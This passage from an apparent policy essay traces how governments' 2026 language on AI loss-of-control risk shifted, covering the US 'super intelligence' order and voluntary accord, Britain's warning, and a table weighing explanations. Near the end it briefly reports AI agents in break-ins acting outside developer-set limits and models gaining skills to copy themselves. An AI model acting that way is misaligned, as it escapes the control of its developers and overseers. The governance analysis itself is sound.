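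China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Council to give equal weight to development and security. China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration but signed neither the first version of the Call nor the November declaration. The November declaration lists only signatories, so China's absence does not prove that it refused to sign. The United States is also missing from the list, though its opposition to new international structures was already clear.

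In November 2026, therefore, fewer governments were willing to sign a text about losing control of AI than in November 2023. The signatories at Bletchley had included both the United States and China, whose companies lead the field.

### "Super Intelligence" and the voluntary pact

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

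Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, and some of them fear it more than anything else in the field. Trump had other reasons for using the term. In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea of renaming AI to July 2025, when Trump complained that the technology was "not artificial" but "pure genius". Trump wrote in the order that the government's terms should reflect "limitless opportunities" for Americans. Several technology executives, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, adopted the new name.

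Trump renamed the technology and not a danger, so this is not relabelling in the sense of the fourfold test. It does complicate later comparisons, because someone searching for "AI risk" in American documents from after September 2026 might find very little and wrongly conclude that officials had stopped discussing the risk.

Trump signed the order hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders about the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). He and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

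CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

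The pact still went further than American policy had in early 2025. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that it provided for internal and outside audits, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. But a voluntary accord lets each company decide how much of its promise to keep, which suits the industry however the president describes the danger.

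By November the American testing centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name did not restore the word "safety", though other governments returned to the subject that year. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the centre's staff as reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

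### A warning from Britain's security institute

The British warning was the strongest from any large government in 2026. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve few or no people, as systems began to improve themselves. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

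Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, and it found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

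In 2023 Rishi Sunak presented loss of control as a remote possibility. Burnham also tried not to alarm people, saying it was not "all doom", but he described a danger on the current course of development. Britain therefore treated the danger as more likely than it had in 2023, although Burnham's words were less dramatic than the extinction statement Sunak had quoted.

Burnham wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads it in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The compact is a harder test of the coalition explanation than the November declaration, because the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia. If the final text keeps a clear warning about loss of control, a large and divided group will have accepted language that earlier summits avoided.

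The British government also announced £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement doesn't divide the new sum between these purposes, so it could pay for a much larger testing programme or mostly for better protection against hackers.

A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry a week before the speech may have helped Burnham make his case. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But such attacks cannot explain the whole speech, because much of it was about AI that improves itself without human direction.

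His government's language was still stronger than the legal duties it proposed. In the announcement, it promised a law on cyber security for essential services and asked AI companies to be open and work with the institute. It did not promise the binding rules on the most powerful models that Labour had included in its 2024 manifesto.

### How the predictions fared

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
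|---|---|---|
| Industry pressure | Governments harden wording only where companies want or tolerate it | Held, but other explanations can account for it |
| Industry pressure | Washington follows when leading companies ask for stronger action | Failed at the UN |
| Audience and coalition | Strong wording returns in smaller groups and at security meetings | Held |
| Audience and coalition | Wording can return without news about AI | No support: governments cited new events |
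| Credibility, as a correction | Governments wait for new evidence and then cite it | Held for the return |
| Credibility, as a tactic | Old words return once they sound respectable | Cannot be separated from a response to events |
| Relocation | Leaders have little need to put the concern back into declarations | Failed outside the United States |
| Relocation | Leaders who return to it draw on security agencies and existing work | Held |

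Industry pressure explains the return of the language poorly. Lobbying spending rose in 2026 while the language hardened, and at the UN the White House rejected what Altman and Amodei had requested. Industry pressure better explains what governments still left out. The June order ruled out compulsory licences, the September pact was voluntary, and much of the November declaration lets developers decide what is appropriate. Companies may have influenced what officials required of them more than how officials described the danger.

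Even this is uncertain, because the executives also changed their language in the same months. In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure could justify "recklessness". When Miliband warned of disaster, he cited the executives. He might have been following industry's lead, or the same break-ins might have alarmed the executives and the ministers separately. Mythos raises the same difficulty, because Anthropic's decision to hold it back was both a company's warning and evidence of what the model could do.

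The coalition explanation accounts well for who signed. Only nine governments endorsed the most explicit text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. But the coalition explanation does not show why at least 13 governments that had accepted the New Delhi text signed the Call seven months later. Both texts were voluntary, and the main thing that had changed for all of these governments was the news about AI.

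New evidence best explains that timing. The American case fits especially well because the June order focused on hacking, the risk Mythos had demonstrated most clearly. Other governments went further and named loss of control. The break-ins gave them some grounds for this too, since AI agents had acted outside the limits their developers had set.

But the return of the warnings does not show that governments had been right to drop them, because evidence was also growing in 2025, while the language softened. By that December the British institute had reported a sharp rise in the skills that models would need to copy themselves, yet two months later governments left the danger out of the New Delhi declaration. Governments seem to have responded much more to public incidents than to laboratory measurements. The Seoul ministers had wanted thresholds so that they could act before a real incident,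 though a sceptic can defend waiting for one.

Relocation fits Britain and the United States in different ways. The British institute kept studying loss of control under its security label, and Burnham then drew on its letter for his warning. The governments in Paris likewise drew on the Seoul commitments and the renamed network of testing institutes. In Washington, concern about hacking moved into the NSA's work, but no comparable document addressed loss of control. Leaders elsewhere who asked for new standards, incident reports and perhaps a new institution cannot have thought existing laws and agencies were enough.
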